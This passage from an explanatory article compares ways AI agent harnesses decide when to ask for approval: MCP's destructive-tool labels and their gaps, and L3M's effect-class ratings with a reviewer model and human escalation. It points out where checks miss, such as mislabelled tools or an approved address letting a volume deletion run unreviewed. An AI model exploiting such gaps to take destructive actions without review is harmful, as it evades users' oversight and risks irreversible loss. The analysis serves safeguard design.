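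Most of the improvement would come from the pessimistic default, since a tool without labels would also trigger a question. The remaining 5.4% are tools labeled as safe. Some of those labels may be accurate by MCP's definition, because the researchers also counted tools that send messages or move money as destructive. Including tools that their automatic search missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 harnesses. A harness could catch some of these tools by skipping the question only for read-only tools.

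The new rule would make applications ask for approval much more often, which could lead to approval fatigue. For tools that the automatic search flagged as risky but that turned out not to be destructive, the applications now ask in 32.5% of pairs and would ask in 82.6% under the new rule.

MCP's labels also apply to a whole tool, so the harness has to treat every call to it alike. If the hosting company marks its tool as destructive, the user gets the same question whether the agent sets `permanent` to true or false. The program in Owiredu-Ashley's study avoids this for email by checking whether the recipient's address belongs to an outsider. A working group on MCP's labels plans to discuss whether software should evaluate some of them at the time of the call. For now, a designer can offer permanent deletion as a separate tool, but the harness would need its own settings to treat the two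 tools differently, since both are destructive by MCP's definition.

### Labels computed from the code

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that doesn't rely on the tool author's label. A tool can reach the outside world only through a fixed set of effect classes, such as reading files, writing files or using the network, and the compiler rejects code that tries to bypass them. Each class is rated by how far the harness can undo its effects, and a tool gets the rating of the least reversible class it uses.

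A person can also limit a class in advance, for example to certain folders or websites. L3M lets the agent call a tool without review if such limits cover every class the tool uses, or if L3M can undo the tool's changes.

| Tool | Can L3M undo it? | Limited in advance? | Reviewed by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a file | Yes, it saves the old contents first | Yes, to the agent's own folders | No |
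| Send code to another server with Git | No | Yes, to named servers | No |
| Run a shell command | No | No | Yes, every time |

In a review, a second model examines the call and may suggest a safer way to do the same job. If the agent and the reviewer still disagree after a short exchange, a person decides.

L3M prevents the most dangerous kind of mislabelling. An author can declare a tool's effects harder to undo than its classes imply, but L3M will not start if the author declares them easier to undo. L3M's developers still have to rate the classes correctly, but they can check a few dozen classes far more carefully than anyone could check the labels on 98,291 tools.

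Computed ratings don't solve the problem of effects that depend on parameters. L3M reviews every shell command, including text searches, and every query to a remote database, even one that changes nothing. For text searches, the reviewer may point the agent to a separate search tool that needs no review.

The rating can also err in the other direction, because it depends on the kind of access a tool has and not on what the receiving system does. L3M can't inspect the code behind another company's API. Once a person has approved that company's address, a request to it counts as limited in advance. If a person had approved Railway's address, for example, a program that sent Railway a request to delete a volume might run without review.
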